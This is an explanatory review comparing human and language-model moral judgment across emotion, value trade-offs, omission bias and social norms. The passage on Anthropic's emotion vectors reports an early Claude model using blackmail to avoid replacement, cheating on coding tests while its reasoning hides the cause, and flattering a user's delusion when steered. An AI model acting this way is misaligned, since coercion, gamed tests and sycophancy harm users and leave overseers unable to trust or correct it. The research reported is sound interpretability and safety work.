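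Researchers can mention an emotion in the text a language model judges, though they can't expose the model to a bad smell as they can a person. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* reports an experiment on 4,678 short descriptions of contested acts from Reddit. For each one, GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion and added them with a fixed phrase, making two versions. For "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter", one version had the narrator "feeling joy" and the other "feeling remorse". Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

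The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four that differ by a few words. Two claims in each group are reasonable and two are unreasonable. For example, it's reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. The researchers counted a reversal when adding an emotion changed which pair had the higher average rating.

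| Model | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

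Small models' ratings moved by as much as 1.2 points, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash hardly moved. The widely quoted figure of 20% comes from a single small model and refers to groups of claims rather than single verdicts. It probably overstates the damage a little, because a group also counts as reversed if the model had it the wrong way round at first and then got it right. Some groups would probably also switch if a model rated the same claims twice. Still, the shifts on the Reddit acts were about as large for acts that most people agree about as for close calls.

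Some of the effects make moral sense. Remorse raised ratings even though it is a negative emotion, and relief tended to lower them. A person who regrets an act seems to recognise what was wrong with it, while relief may suggest that the narrator expected to be caught. A judge who worked through the details of a case would consider such clues, so a shift in the rating isn't always an error. But a person's joy doesn't seem to be a good reason to rate their claim about dinner as more reasonable.

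The study concludes that people don't show these shifts, but its evidence is weak. Four annotators rated 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with positive emotions added, and 4.07 with negative ones. One annotator rated the negative versions 0.85 points higher than the originals, and another 0.26 points lower. All four annotators, like the models, judged situations more acceptable when they included remorse. The prompt also told the models to consider how much acceptability changes with the emotions added, which encourages them to find a difference.

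The experiment is also only loosely comparable to the work on disgust, because the model reads about the narrator's feeling, whereas the people judging in the disgust studies had the feeling themselves. The results show that emotion words influence the verdicts of weaker models, which textual and semantic matching would both predict.

### Paying to punish

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, tried to get closer to a model's own reactions by using a game. Two players have earned 30 points together, and one decides how to divide them. The split is either equal or unfair, at worst 20 to 10. A third player, who has 10 points and no stake in the division, sees the split and can give up between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. Doing so brings the third player no material benefit, so people who do it presumably care about fairness or are angry on someone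 else's behalf.

In the experiment, 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults took the role of the third player for 60 rounds, one for each combination of six splits and ten prices. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each played the same rounds 1,017 times. Each time, a persona prompt gave the model one human player's age, gender and psychological test scores, including scores for sensitivity to injustice and strength of emotional reactions. After seeing the split, and again after choosing, every player rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were on scales from −100 to 100.

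People punished more as the splits became more unfair and less as punishing became more expensive. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The models' punishment rates jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high however unfair the split became.

All four models reported worse feelings about unfair splits than people did, and in three of them those feelings correlated more strongly with punishment than in people. After controlling for the price of punishing, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.19 for people, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, showed a weaker correlation than people and punished more when punishing cost more.

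As punishment became more expensive, people's feelings mattered less to their choice, as if they were weighing their anger against the money. In the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reported feelings mattered more at high prices. Liu and colleagues estimated price's contribution to the choices at 31% in people and between 11% and 28% in the models. This could be because a model has nothing to lose, while the people were playing for real money, though only a hundredth of a yuan per point.

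Liu and colleagues also ran the game without asking players about their feelings. Both people and models punished less in this version, and the difference was larger in three of the models than in people. To check whether the rating task itself was responsible, the team had other human players solve equations on the same kind of grid. These players punished less than those who reported their feelings.

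The experiment shows that asking about emotion causes more punishment. The researchers take this as causal evidence that models use emotion to decide, and suggest that the choice may pass through an intermediate emotional state. But a model's answer becomes part of the text from which it predicts its next move. If it has just written that its feelings are at −80, the text describes somebody who is furious about an unfair split, and in most stories such a person goes on to punish. The model could punish more simply by continuing the story consistently, even if nothing in it worked like an emotion before the question. Researchers need to look inside a model to tell which explanation is correct.

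### Emotion representations inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 stories about characters who felt it. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so a story about a desperate man had to show his desperation through what he did, said and thought. They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion, they averaged the activity on its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions, much as Yu and colleagues did with moral foundations. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity that stands for one emotion.

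A simple check suggests that these vectors depend on more than word choice. The researchers gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, varying only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

To find out whether the vectors affect what the model does, the researchers added or subtracted them while it ran. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the research, reports that the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across similar scenarios. The model tested was an early version of Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely uses blackmail.

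The added vectors were only 5% of the typical size of the model's activity. Strengthening "desperate" by this amount raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and weakening "calm" raised it to 66%. Weakening "desperate" or strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero.

The same two vectors affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly. As the researchers moved "desperate" from strongly suppressed to strongly boosted, the share of runs with cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. The model's written reasoning sometimes showed no trace of desperation even when the added vector had caused the cheating. Someone who read only that reasoning would miss the cause, as people can when they explain their own verdicts.

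Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but at high levels the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect didn't depend only on whether the emotion was positive or negative. Strengthening "loving" made the model flatter users. When a user said their paintings predicted disasters, it encouraged the belief, whereas the unaltered model politely disagreed.

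These results show effects on behaviour, but the researchers didn't ask the altered model to rate acts as right or wrong. The closest evidence on moral judgment comes from the runs in which they weakened "nervous". The model usually expressed some ethical concern even when it went on to blackmail, but with less nervousness it showed few reservations, and in one run it wrote that the blackmail was "ethically justified". That looks like a changed verdict, though the model may have decided on the blackmail first and justified it afterwards.

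A better test would copy Koenigs and colleagues' study of brain-damaged patients. Researchers could weaken the model's vectors for horror, guilt and compassion, then give it the same dilemmas. If these vectors do for the model what social emotions do for people, it should approve of smothering the baby more often but still reject abandoning a baby for convenience.

### From naming an emotion to feeling one

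People often confuse several claims about emotion in models, though each needs different evidence. Models can name emotions and reason about them, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which models did better than people on some standard tests of emotional intelligence. Emotion words in a case can also change a model's moral verdict, though the stronger models' verdicts barely changed in the 2026 experiment. In one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, internal representations of emotion change preferences and behaviour, but no one has yet shown that these representations change moral verdicts.

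None of this evidence shows that a model feels anything. Models learn from many texts in which people say they are outraged, so a model would probably report outrage whether or not it felt anything. The emotion vectors can't settle whether it does, because a representation of fear can affect behaviour without the model feeling afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and leave open whether the model has any experience.

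The claim that people judge with emotion and models judge without it therefore oversimplifies both. People with severely blunted social emotions still reach ordinary verdicts on most dilemmas, so much of human moral judgment does not require strong feelings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that the counterpart of emotion in a model is arithmetic, but in Claude some of that arithmetic affects behaviour in ways that resemble the effects of human emotion. Like Yu and colleagues' results on moral foundations, this is compatible with semantic matching, but it rules out the idea that emotion is only something a model writes about.

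Human emotion still differs greatly from its counterpart in the model. It involves a body, with a racing heart and stress hormones, and it tends to last. If Dana's lie upset you at lunch, you might still be short with her in the afternoon. Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting state in Claude. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next bit of text, and they represent the user's fear or a fictional character's in the same way as the assistant's own. The model can use earlier parts of the conversation to activate the same emotion again, so its replies may seem to come from a steady mood even if no emotional state persists from one word to the next.

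## How do people and models weigh values that conflict?

Dana could have reported her friend's mistake instead of lying to her manager. Reporting it would have been fairer but less loyal. A choice like this, in which serving one value means compromising another, is a value trade-off.

When values conflict, people often give some weight to each. In the punishment game that Liu and colleagues ran, neither fairness nor money alone decided people's choices. People also weigh a person's good deeds against the bad ones. In experiments from the 1970s that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, the worst deed dominated people's verdicts and good deeds only partly made up for it.

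### Values that people refuse to trade

Some trade-offs offend people. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred when a person treats it as too important to exchange for ordinary goods such as money, or even to compare with them. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other needs, such as better equipment. Participants were outraged if the administrator chose the other needs. Even if he saved the boy, they thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide. But when he had to choose between two sick boys, they thought better of him for taking a long time.

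Tetlock calls the choice between the boy and the budget a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against a secular one. The choice between two boys is a tragic trade-off, with a sacred value on each side. A child's life is at stake in both, so people must be judging the administrator partly by which comparisons he is willing to make. Still, hospitals do ration expensive operations, and people tend to object less when someone reframes a taboo trade-off as a tragic one, for instance by pointing out that the million dollars would save other patients.

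### The weighted-choice model

The standard mathematical model of choice has no place for such refusals. It gives each value a weight and makes the probability of an option depend on the weighted differences between the options:

$$P(\text{report}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k w_k x_k}}$$

Here $x_k$ is how much better reporting serves value $k$ than keeping quiet does, and $w_k$ is the weight of that value. The formula is a logistic function, which turns any sum into a probability, and a sum of zero gives 50%.

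Let $x$ be +1 for fairness, which reporting serves better, and −1 for loyalty, which it serves worse. Suppose Dana gives loyalty a weight of 1.2 and fairness a weight of 1.0. The weighted sum is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so she has a 45% probability of reporting her friend. Someone with weights of 0.4 for loyalty and 1.6 for fairness has a sum of 1.2 and a 77% probability of reporting.

A researcher sees only the choices and has to infer the weights from them. One case isn't enough, because weights of 2.2 and 2.0 give the same 45% as 1.2 and 1.0. Changing the stakes distinguishes the two pairs. If the client stands to lose twice as much, so that $x$ for fairness is 2, weights of 1.2 and 1.0 predict reporting 69% of the time, while 2.2 and 2.0 predict 86%.

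Even well-estimated weights describe people's choices but not how they made them. A 45% rate of reporting a friend could come from a hundred people who all hesitate and choose almost at random, from 45 who would always report and 55 who never would, or from people who follow a quick intuition without comparing anything. The formula also assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss on another. A researcher who fitted it to choices about the boy's transplant would find a very large weight on his life but would miss that people resent the comparison.

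Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) show in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* that similar verdicts can reflect different weights. They used a related model to estimate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral rules and a general preference for doing nothing. Six language models judged dilemmas alone and in discussion with one or two copies of themselves. In discussion, all six became more willing to accept directly harming one person for the sake of others.

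Groups of people shift the same way, and an earlier study attributed the human shift to greater sensitivity to consequences. In the language models, the shift came with weaker sensitivity to rules or with greater impartiality between strangers and people close to them. Keshmirian and colleagues caution that these patterns in the models' output don't reveal a cognitive process.

### The Moral Machine

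The best-known experiment on human moral trade-offs is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions from it in 2018. The cases differ in nine features, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are crossing legally, and whether the car must swerve to spare them.

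The researchers calculate how much each feature changes a group's chance of survival, averaged over all the other features. If larger groups survive 75% of the time and smaller ones 25%, the effect of group size is 0.5. People's strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on such cases. The models broadly shared the human preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be less compromising. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested many later models and found that larger open models came closer to people, although updating a model didn't reliably bring it closer. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that a single model's preferences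 changed with the language of the question, and some of those preferences were far from human ones.

A model can choose in a more uncompromising way than people do without having different priorities from them. In the weighted-choice formula, doubling every weight makes choices more predictable without changing which value matters more. A single model that answers consistently will therefore look more extreme than a group of people who disagree with each other.

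Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, raise a more basic problem. Models' answers to these dilemmas shifted when the researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold. That conclusion is probably too sweeping for strong preferences, such as humans over pets, but a bias towards one label could easily hide a weak preference or create the appearance of one.

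### Doing nothing and saying no

People also tend to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. Researchers measure it by describing the same choice twice and switching which option happens by default. Counting how often someone chooses to do nothing can't measure the bias, because doing nothing is sometimes the better option.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, give the example of a badly injured deer. In one version, your friend will put it down only if you say so, and the question is whether you will. In the other, your friend is about to put it down, and the question is whether you will stop them. If you answer "no" both times, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies in the second, so your answers can't both be based on what happens to the deer.

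The weighted-choice formula can represent this by subtracting a penalty $b$ from the sum for any option that requires acting. Suppose someone mildly favours ending the deer's suffering, by 0.5, and has a penalty of 1. The sum for telling the friend to go ahead is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 38%. The sum for stopping the friend is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which gives 18%. The deer therefore dies 38% of the time in the first version and 82% in the second. Without the penalty, it would die 62% of the time in both.

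*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first study, 285 Americans and the four models answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. They also answered nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought.

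The models chose the altruistic option more often than people did in the group problems. In the moral dilemmas, they chose inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Dolan reports that the bias toward inaction and the tendency to answer "no" both persisted in a second study, with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third, with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o did not tend to answer "no".

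In a fourth study, researchers looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta trained as a chatbot showed both biases. The version with only pre-training didn't, and neither did Centaur, the psychology-trained version that Schröder and colleagues also tested. This suggests that assistant training creates or strengthens the biases, perhaps because raters prefer cautious replies, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

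Results differ for other dilemmas. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, people and models facing a trolley problem could push someone, flip a switch or do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet flipped the switch, while 39.2% of people chose to do nothing. The trolley problem is so famous that the models had probably learned the usual answer.

OpenAI's models have differed greatly in how strongly they prefer inaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that GPT-4o agreed to divert the trolley 41.5% of the time and never agreed to push the man off the footbridge. For o1-mini, a reasoning model, the figures were 99.2% and 40.1%. We therefore can't assume that a model's successors will share its preference for inaction.

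Lee and colleagues report the most recent measurements, from testing 13 models on 218 pairs like the two versions of the deer case. GPT-4o chose inaction in both versions for 6% of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 18%, and Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, for 55%. In each of the three model families where they compared two sizes, the larger model did this less often.

These rates overstate how common the bias is, because the researchers selected pairs likely to expose it. The average for eight of the models was 30% on the selected pairs and about 12% on a sample of the rest. "No" always meant inaction in this test, so a model that tends to answer "no" would score the same as one that avoids acting. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so only the earlier experiments show that models have more of this bias than people do.

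The effect of reasoning depended heavily on its timing. When Lee and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, the average rate of double inaction fell from 30% to 14%, although the share of pairs in which models intervened both times rose from 6% to 14%. When the models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, the rate of double inaction rose to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning after a first answer may rationalise it.

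### How many values do models use?

A model could choose sensibly between two values and still overlook others that people would consider. Russo and colleagues tested this with their Moral Dilemma Dataset, the 1,618 Reddit dilemmas on which models matched human verdicts well only where commenters agreed. To make it, they had GPT-4o-mini retell 22,451 posts without the forum's style, then kept only the 7.2% that it never associated with the forum, so that models would be less likely to recall the original discussions.

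Russo and colleagues extracted 3,783 different expressions of value from the reasons people and models gave for their verdicts. Many were very specific, such as the emotional well-being of a particular brother. With help from GPT-4o-mini and five human annotators, they grouped these into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

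The researchers also measured the variety of values mentioned within each dilemma using normalised entropy, which is 0 when every mention is of the same value and 1 when mentions are spread evenly over all the values. The average was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the gap was widest where people disagreed about the verdict.

Part of this gap comes from comparing a crowd with an individual. Dozens of commenters with different upbringings respond to a dilemma, whereas one model's repeated answers all come from the same parameters. One person who answered the same question forty times would probably mention few values too. Consistent with this, a "council" that drew its answers from several models came closer to the human split of verdicts than any single model, with an average difference of 0.22 compared with 0.25 for the best single models. The commenters aren't a sample of the public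 either, and *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* adds a study of 510 Americans because the forum's users may not be representative.

Models can also use more values than they mention unprompted. For each answer, Russo and colleagues gave models a list of values to consider, drawn at random roughly in proportion to how often people mention them on that topic. This improved alignment with people by 64.3% and increased the variety of values by 13.1%. Without such a list, a chatbot's advice will tend to mention autonomy, care and well-being, even if people would have raised the welfare of a child or the need to talk things over.

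### Adding up good and bad acts

Most tests have a model judge one act at a time, but we often judge people on several. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model's verdict on a person follows from its verdicts on that person's separate acts. They tested ten leading models from nine companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Each model first compared pairs of people, each described by a single act, and chose the morally better person. Zhang and colleagues used these choices to give each of 229 acts an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Elo ratings also use a logistic function, so the difference between two acts' ratings predicts how often the model will prefer one to the other. The models then compared 160 imaginary people described by two acts each, and Zhang and colleagues used those choices to rate each person.

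The sum of the ratings of a person's two acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people, but extreme acts counted for more than they would in a simple sum. For example, someone who rescued a stranger from a burning building but once punched a friend might have the same sum as someone who returned a lost wallet and helped a neighbour move. All ten models tended to rank the first kind of person higher, by 35 points on average. This effect is small, since a 35-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of the time.

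The pattern was similar for bad acts. People with one extreme wrong and one minor virtue ranked below people with two minor wrongs, although the sums in that comparison were less evenly matched. This resembles the human tendency to judge people mainly by their worst deed.

Zhang and colleagues also gave ten of the comparisons to 25 people. Where one person's sum was much higher, 91.2% of the human choices agreed with the models. Five comparisons set a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong against a person with two minor virtues. In those, only 62.4% of the human choices agreed with the models, and with so few participants the true figure could be close to half. All ten models favoured the same person in each of these five comparisons, even though they came from different companies.

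A model can give nearly additive verdicts without evaluating the structure of a case. A program that averages word vectors, as the Moral Choice Machine's encoder did, would give roughly additive verdicts on two unrelated acts, such as rescuing the stranger and punching the friend in this experiment. Structure matters more when one fact changes the moral meaning of another, as when the person Dana lies to turns out to be a mugger. The extra weight on extreme acts rules out simple addition, but a semantic matcher could have learned that weighting from the way people write about heroes and criminals.

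### Are models bad at moral reasoning?

*MOREBENCH* more directly tests how models weigh values by grading the reasoning itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically damaging). Another language model then judged whether the reasoning met each criterion.

The benchmark's developers graded the thinking traces of 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. The models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about "logical process", which includes making reasonable trade-offs between conflicting priorities. (The developers' text gives 41.5%, but their scores for the individual models average 47.9%.)

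Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that low scores on this benchmark mostly reflect how it tests and grades models. They had models write criteria for judging an analysis of each dilemma, as the experts had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' lists. The same models' open-ended answers had met only 68% to 72% of the experts' criteria. A model may therefore recognise a consideration and still leave it out of an answer.

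Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the experts' criteria were too specific. The instructions had asked the experts for criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. Suppose a criterion for Dana's case required an answer to mention the client's losses and explain why they outweigh the friend's job. An answer that discussed the losses but defended loyalty would fail. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and propose more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. This changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models' open-ended answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

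Zhu and Lazar make the stronger case about what the low scores mean. Many criteria demanded more than a good answer needs, and *MOREBENCH* itself contains further evidence for their view. Experts tried to write high-quality answers to 30 of the dilemmas, and those answers averaged only 0.53 and 0.55. It isn't clear whether the scale starts at 0 or at −1, so 0.53 could mean 53% or about 77%, but either way good human answers fell well short of full marks. For the closed models, the benchmark's developers also had to grade summaries of the thinking, which may leave out considerations the model weighed.

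Zhu and Lazar's positive claim, that models are good at moral reasoning, has weaker support. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81% of the experts' criteria, so listing criteria seems to require little more than knowing what people usually mention in such cases. Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 on the rewritten criteria and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so these criteria barely separate weak models from strong ones. Zhu and Lazar also scored answers from the two models that had rewritten and reviewed the criteria.

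Their evidence is weakest on how models weigh conflicting considerations. They say the higher scores show that models can do this, but concede that the criteria can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it. An answer can mention the client's money, the friend's job and the duty to be honest without giving any of them a definite weight. To find the weights, researchers would have to double the client's losses and see whether the model became more willing to report the friend.

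## How do people and models use social norms and relationships?

What the people around you do and expect partly determines how much loyalty to a friend should count against fairness to a client. Perhaps nobody at Dana's firm reports a colleague's mistake to the manager, and coworkers would soon avoid anyone who did. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri analyses such rules in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006).

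According to Bicchieri, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain type of situation and would prefer to follow it if they held two beliefs. If the rule is to keep quiet about colleagues' mistakes, Dana would need to believe that enough of her colleagues keep quiet (an empirical expectation) and that enough of them think she ought to (a normative expectation). Some people comply once they hold both beliefs. Others comply only if they also think their colleagues might reward or punish them, for example with gossip, open criticism or exclusion.

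Dana's preference is therefore conditional. If she found out that her colleagues routinely reported each other, she would no longer want to keep quiet for the sake of the norm. Habits and moral rules don't have to depend on what other people do. You would brush your teeth even if nobody else did, and someone who thinks lying is wrong may refuse to lie even if everyone else in the office lies.

A norm can exist even when few people follow it. Suppose 30 of the 40 people in an office would follow a rule against reporting problems as long as they believed that most of the others followed it and expected them to. Those 30 are enough to make the rule a norm. If a rumour convinces 20 of them that everyone else has started reporting problems, only ten still follow the rule, but it remains a norm. Conversely, people may all obey a rule that most of them privately dislike, because each takes the others'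 obedience as a sign of approval.

Bicchieri thinks people often follow norms without deliberating. They compare a situation with similar ones they remember, and the comparison brings a rule to mind. This is a kind of matching, like Haidt's intuitions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a rival account, by Geoffrey Brennan and three colleagues, in which norms function to make people accountable to each other. It also cites a 1969 study in which people's beliefs about what society expected were a better predictor of whether they discriminated than their own views were. Both accounts distinguish knowing a norm from having other people hold you to it. For example, a visitor to Dana's office can learn all its customs without anyone there caring whether the visitor follows them.

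### What models learn from text, and what they lack

Text contains plenty of evidence about norms because people describe what others do and complain when someone acts differently. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured how much models learn about norms from text. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview. 555 Americans each rated 50 of the situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the models estimated the average rating for each situation.

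GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 participants' own ratings were. Three later models, including GPT-5, did better than 96% to 99% of participants. The comparison favored the models, though, because they were estimating the average while participants were giving their own opinions. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus may still know that other passengers disapprove. The study therefore shows that models can estimate American norms very accurately, but not that they can do so better than Americans.

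The models also made some odd mistakes, which tended to be similar across models. For example, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43. The difference may be due to interpretation, if the model's rating was for reading something like a novel and people's ratings were for reading a hymn book.

A model has no position in the group, so nobody will shun it if it recommends reporting Dana's friend. Human whistleblowers usually have much more to lose. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers in its sample worked for the organisation they exposed, and that only 13% sought anonymity. Many suffered retaliation. The cases were famous, so the sample probably underrepresents people who stayed anonymous.

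Assistant training partly takes the place of social pressure, because raters' approval and disapproval influence how a model replies. But the raters give their feedback before the conversation starts, and they may not share the norms of Dana's office.

People have different expectations of models than of each other. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examined expectations of models that act on someone's behalf in the ultimatum game and in the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide the money. People thought a model dividing the money should be neither ungenerous nor too generous. They didn't object to a model that enforced fairness when responding to another player's offer. A model that had learned only how people should treat each other could therefore break the norms people apply to it.

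### Reporting a friend

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests whether models use what they know about relationships in their own verdicts. In each case, someone witnesses a crime, and the offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The crimes are fraud, burglary and assault, each at four levels of severity. In the mildest fraud, for example, the offender adds $20 to a travel expense, and in the worst, the offender adds $20,000 to a department's travel budget.

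Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, answered three yes-or-no questions about these cases: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?" Combining the questions with several wordings of each case gave 1,296 prompts.

On average, the models said in more than 90% of cases that reporting the crime was right, and in more than 90% that they would report it. They predicted that people would report it in only about half. All three rates rose with the severity of the crime and fell as the relationship between the witness and the offender became closer, but closeness had much more effect on the predictions about people. When the offender was the witness's best friend and the crime was a serious burglary, o3-mini said that reporting was right because it protects others and maintains justice, but predicted that people wouldn't report, because they would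 feel they were betraying a friend.

The researchers also counted moral words in the models' explanations. The share of loyalty words rose as the relationship became closer, especially in the predictions about people. But their list of loyalty words includes "family" and "kin", so an explanation that merely mentions the relationship counts as appealing to loyalty. A second method that did not use a word list gave a similar pattern.

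The models predict that many people won't report a friend, which in Bicchieri's terms is an empirical expectation, but this has little effect on their answers about what they would do themselves. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because if reporting a violent assault is a moral duty, other people's failure to do it is no excuse. Adapting to others is easier to justify for the $20 expense claim, where colleagues may agree on what is worth reporting. The researchers add that giving loyalty so little weight may be coherent but favours some cultures over others, since many collectivist cultures treat duties to family and friends as central to morality.

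*Mind the Gap*, an earlier abstract on the same experiment, suggests that models speaking for themselves seem bound by an implicit duty to uphold fairness and safety. Training may well produce such answers, but the evidence has several weaknesses:

- People may show the same gap. Bicchieri describes a survey from the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed in Oregon said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. The whistleblowing study has no human answers to its three questions, so we can't tell whether models differ more from their predictions of others than people do.
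- The offender is a friend of "someone", and the model then has to say whether "you" report it. A model that takes this literally has no friendship to betray.
- Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and the models' predictions put the cases in nearly the same order as the annotators did. But the annotators decided whether each case *should* be reported, which doesn't tell us what people would do.
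- The gap isn't universal. The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model, and one of them predicted that people would report 75% of the time but called reporting right only 58% of the time.

Researchers could test whether a model has anything like a conditional preference by telling it what the witness's colleagues do and expect. Dana's answer might change if she learned that everyone in the office reports mistakes. In a 2024 experiment that the whistleblowing study cites, people's moral beliefs changed after they learned how others behave.

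### Breaking a rule for someone close

Relationships can also make people more willing to break a rule. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* started with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as not killing or not breaking the law. GPT-4o then added details that psychologists have found to change human judgments. Some stated the good consequences of breaking the rule, some described the suffering it would relieve, and some made the person who would benefit a relative or friend.

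Twenty-two models answered each version 60 times, with varied question formats and the two actions in both orders. The researchers then calculated the shift, which is the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action with the added detail minus the probability without it:

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{detail added}) - P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{original})$$

They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any dilemma. The table shows the changes to one dilemma, in which the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the gang's leader. It also shows the average shifts across dilemmas, in percentage points. The models' averages come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations.

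| Kind of detail | Change to the hostage case | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing him could also prevent further crimes | +8 | +10 |
| Emotion | The hostages scream and plead for help | +11 | +6 |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | +12 | +5 |

People reacted most to relationships, while the models on average reacted most to consequences. The human ranking is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the three shifts overlap almost completely. Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family over consequences, and most were Europeans under 35. Still, these findings and the whistleblowing results together suggest that relationships affect models' verdicts in the same direction as people's, but less strongly.

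A model whose average shift is similar to people's could still be shifting on different dilemmas. When the researchers compared which dilemmas shifted most when the beneficiary was someone close, the correlation with people was only 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.03 for GPT-5.1. The highest correlation for any model was 0.47, and with 20 dilemmas, chance could produce correlations up to about 0.45. People also shifted strongly in dilemmas with an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger, but the models barely shifted. The researchers suspect that training models to follow instructions makes them treat the order as binding.

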